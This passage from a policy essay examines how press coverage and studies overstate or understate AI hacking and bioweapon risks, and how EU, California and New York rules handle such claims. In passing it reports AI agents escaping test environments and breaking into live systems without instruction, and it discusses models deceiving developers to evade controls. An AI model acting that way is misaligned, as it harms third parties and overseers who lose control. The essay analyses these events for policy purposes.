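The Decoder reported AISI's April tests under the headline "Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end". This is better than many headlines because it mentions the weak defences. It is also close to AISI's own conclusion, except that AISI limited its conclusion to small networks that the attacker had already entered. A headline that claims only what the test showed would be:

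> Claude Mythos takes over a simulated company network with no defenders in 3 of 10 attempts, starting from inside

The new headline replaces "can" with a success rate and refers to one simulated network instead of real networks in general. It drops "end-to-end" because the testers had placed the model inside the network, so the model never had to break in. The new headline is nearly twice as long as the original, but an editor with less space could use "Claude Mythos takes over simulated company network in 3 of 10 tests".

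Other coverage of the same tests was misleading in different ways. BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve* implies that no earlier model had solved any of the puzzles. AISI said only that no model could do so before April 2025, a year before it tested Mythos Preview. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* made the model sound weaker than it was by reporting that it struggled with "real-world attack chains". The chain was a simulation, and Mythos Preview had got further through it than any other model. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* gave both the success rate and the lack of defenders, which shows that a news story can include these details.

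Commentators can also draw too broad a conclusion from a success against a real target. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the policy analyst Connor Axiotes claimed in the Daily Mail that the Bank of England had weaker defences than Hugging Face and that all high street banks "could be easily infiltrated", according to Investment International. In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey (2026) agreed that the risk was serious but called the claim about the Bank "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous". The intrusion provides no evidence about any bank's defences. Bailey couldn't give much evidence either, because details of the Bank's defences would help attackers. Apart from his letter, the column doesn't seem to have led to any official action.

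### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (2025), Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues at MIT's business school and the security company Safe Security counted 2,811 ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. They linked 2,272 of these, or 80.83%, to criminal groups that they believed used AI. In their summary, they restated this as "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

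The list of AI-using groups has eight names, and the attacks by those eight add up to exactly 2,272, so the count included every attack by a listed group, whether or not it involved AI. A group that once asked a chatbot to write an email would count as much as one that ran whole attacks with AI. The result also depends heavily on how a few groups are labeled. LockBit, the largest, accounts for 815 attacks, and if it were not labeled as AI-using, the share would drop from 81% to 52%.

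The evidence for some of the labels was poor. For Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, Siegel and colleagues cited an article whose title described the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", after the period they studied. They also cited advisories from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, but Gooding (2025) reports in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of these mention AI. They described WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered too, though both were 2017 outbreaks that spread through ordinary code.

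The claim became stronger as others repeated it. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" the attacks and that criminals no longer relied on coordinating them by hand. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the MIT paper "absolutely ridiculous", and MIT had taken it offline by 31 October. Techzine reports that MIT also gave its blog post about the paper a more neutral title.

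No official decision seems to rest on the figure. The withdrawal shows only that this method couldn't measure how much ransomware groups use AI, not that they avoid it. A better study would examine a random sample of attacks for traces of AI, but it still would not measure uplift, because the groups might have carried out the same attacks without AI.

### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET found ransomware on VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files for malicious code. The program, which ESET named PromptLock, used an open model from OpenAI to write its attack code as it ran. ESET (2025) called it "the first known AI-powered ransomware", but said it hadn't seen PromptLock used in an actual attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work.

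News coverage sometimes dropped this caveat. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* reported that hackers had finally found a practical use for AI models that run on a person's own computer. In fact, researchers at New York University (NYU) had built the ransomware, PromptLock, to find out whether AI could run a ransomware attack from start to finish. Md Raz, the study's lead author, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded it during final testing, and that presenting it as malware found in use had "really made coverage widespread". ESET updated its post on 3 September but stood by its description.

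That description is defensible, since the program is ransomware and does use AI. But many readers will assume that newly discovered ransomware belongs to criminals, so ESET should have put the word "prototype" next to the description.

NYU Tandon's correction, *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, makes a different merged claim. It says the team built the prototype to show how AI could carry out complete attacks "without requiring coding knowledge". Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers wrote the program, so the prototype can't show what people without coding knowledge could do.

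No official decision seems to have followed from the mistake. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists PromptLock as a possible threat that had caused no harm. Despite the correction, there was evidence that criminals were using AI. The same month, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them.

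### Null results and out-of-date results

Merged claims can also make AI look safer than the evidence shows, especially when a study finds no significant difference. RAND announced its 2024 study of attack planning in a press release titled *Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack*. A small study can miss a real difference, and the risk of an attack depends on much more than the quality of a written plan. The title sensibly limited the claim to "current" AI, but quoting it today makes the claim seem to apply to today's models.

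At least one company used a null result in deciding to release a model. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that its model gave no significant uplift to people writing plans for biological and chemical attacks. Meta concluded that releasing the model carried little risk, and let anyone download it. This was probably right, because the model was weak by today's standards. But Meta couldn't have withdrawn the model if a larger trial had later found an effect.

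The Active Site trial is easy to misuse in the same way. It found no significant improvement in how many novices completed the core tasks. Treating this as proof that AI doesn't help is wrong, because the results are compatible with AI having more than doubled the completion rate. No government decision seems to rest on this misreading.

A correct result can also become misleading when the models change. Epoch AI found that some sceptics judged Mythos Preview by tests of a weaker early version. IAPS said that no model had finished AISI's simulated industrial network, but according to Shah, that stopped being true in May. RAND's own re-test with agents soon superseded its hacking trial.

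A study's publication date can hide the age of the models it used. "A 2026 study found no significant benefit from AI" is a true but misleading description of the Active Site trial, because the trial used models from mid-2025. Naming the models in the description would avoid the confusion.

### What laws require companies to report

Legislators could discourage merged claims by making companies say which kind of result supports each conclusion. The EU's code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require companies to report on risk, but none clearly requires this.

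| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which the EU has enforced for these models since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Reporting on a new model | Tests, risk estimates and safeguards, sent to the EU's AI Office | Published summary of how the company assessed catastrophic risk | Largely follows California |
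| Incidents to report | Serious harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm | Largely follows California |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |

The EU code comes closest to distinguishing the kinds of result. It lists methods including question sets, simulations and studies of human uplift, and it calls for companies to try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would. But companies can choose among the methods, and they don't have to say when a conclusion about uplift rests only on question sets. The AI Office may notice the gap in the full report, but the public may see only a summary.

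SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A virology test or a simulated attack is only indirect evidence about such an outcome, and the law doesn't require companies to explain each step from the test to the harm.

The law bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A merged claim in a safety report could break this rule unless it was reasonable and made in good faith. The rule doesn't apply to journalists, officials or outside researchers, who made many of the claims described above.

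SB 53's incident rules could miss a real attack that does limited damage. Nobody reported any deaths or injuries from the Hugging Face intrusion, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Escaping a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did, isn't necessarily deception, though a lawyer could argue that this escape qualified. The EU code is broader here because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt.

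### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission may soon have to decide how EU law applies to tests that reach real systems. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

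Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI and Anthropic could say that they meant to run simulations and that the contact with real systems was accidental. The Act's definition gives them some support, because it describes real-world testing as something a company does on purpose to gather data. But the owners of those systems never agreed to take part, and what happened to them doesn't depend on what the testers intended.

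The exemption may also apply to only some of the models. The incidents at both companies involved several models, some unreleased, so the Commission would need to know whether each was already on the market when the test took place.

Developers often test their strongest models before release and with safeguards off, so a broad exemption would leave out many of the most dangerous tests. But heavy fines for accidents that companies disclose voluntarily could make other companies less willing to search their records. The Commission could reduce this problem by lowering penalties when companies disclose accidents promptly, and by penalising poor isolation of a test more heavily than a bad result.

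### Whether to wait for real-world proof

People have used AI to steal data from real organisations, and agents have broken into live systems without being told to. Although many claims about dangerous AI capabilities have been exaggerated, the argument that governments should wait until AI causes serious real-world harm is therefore already out of date for hacking. Governments know these attacks are possible, but they still don't know how often they succeed or how much AI adds.

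Waiting for proof would be much more dangerous in biology, because the proof might be an attack that kills many people. Wet-lab trials are too slow to give an early warning, so governments have the same reason to act on incomplete evidence that OpenAI had when it could not rule out a dangerous ability.

Governments can act early without overstating the evidence, and overstating it can lead them to the wrong measures. An official who believes that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks may pay for defences against AI when stolen passwords are the bigger problem. False alarms also make people more likely to ignore later warnings.

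The amount of evidence a government needs for a measure should depend on how burdensome the measure is and whether it can be undone. A simulated attack is enough reason to repair government systems, to ask for early access to a model or to require companies to report incidents. Long-term limits on who can use a model need stronger evidence, preferably of uplift or of success against defended systems. If anyone will be able to download a model, the developer rather than the government should need good evidence before going ahead, because nobody can undo the release.

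Governments can also collect better evidence while they act. IAPS recommends a US bureau of cyber statistics to track whether AI is increasing the number of attacks. It also recommends more government testing, so that officials depend less on developers' reports. Trump's order provides for some of that testing, but the process is classified, so the public can't check whether officials describe the results accurately.
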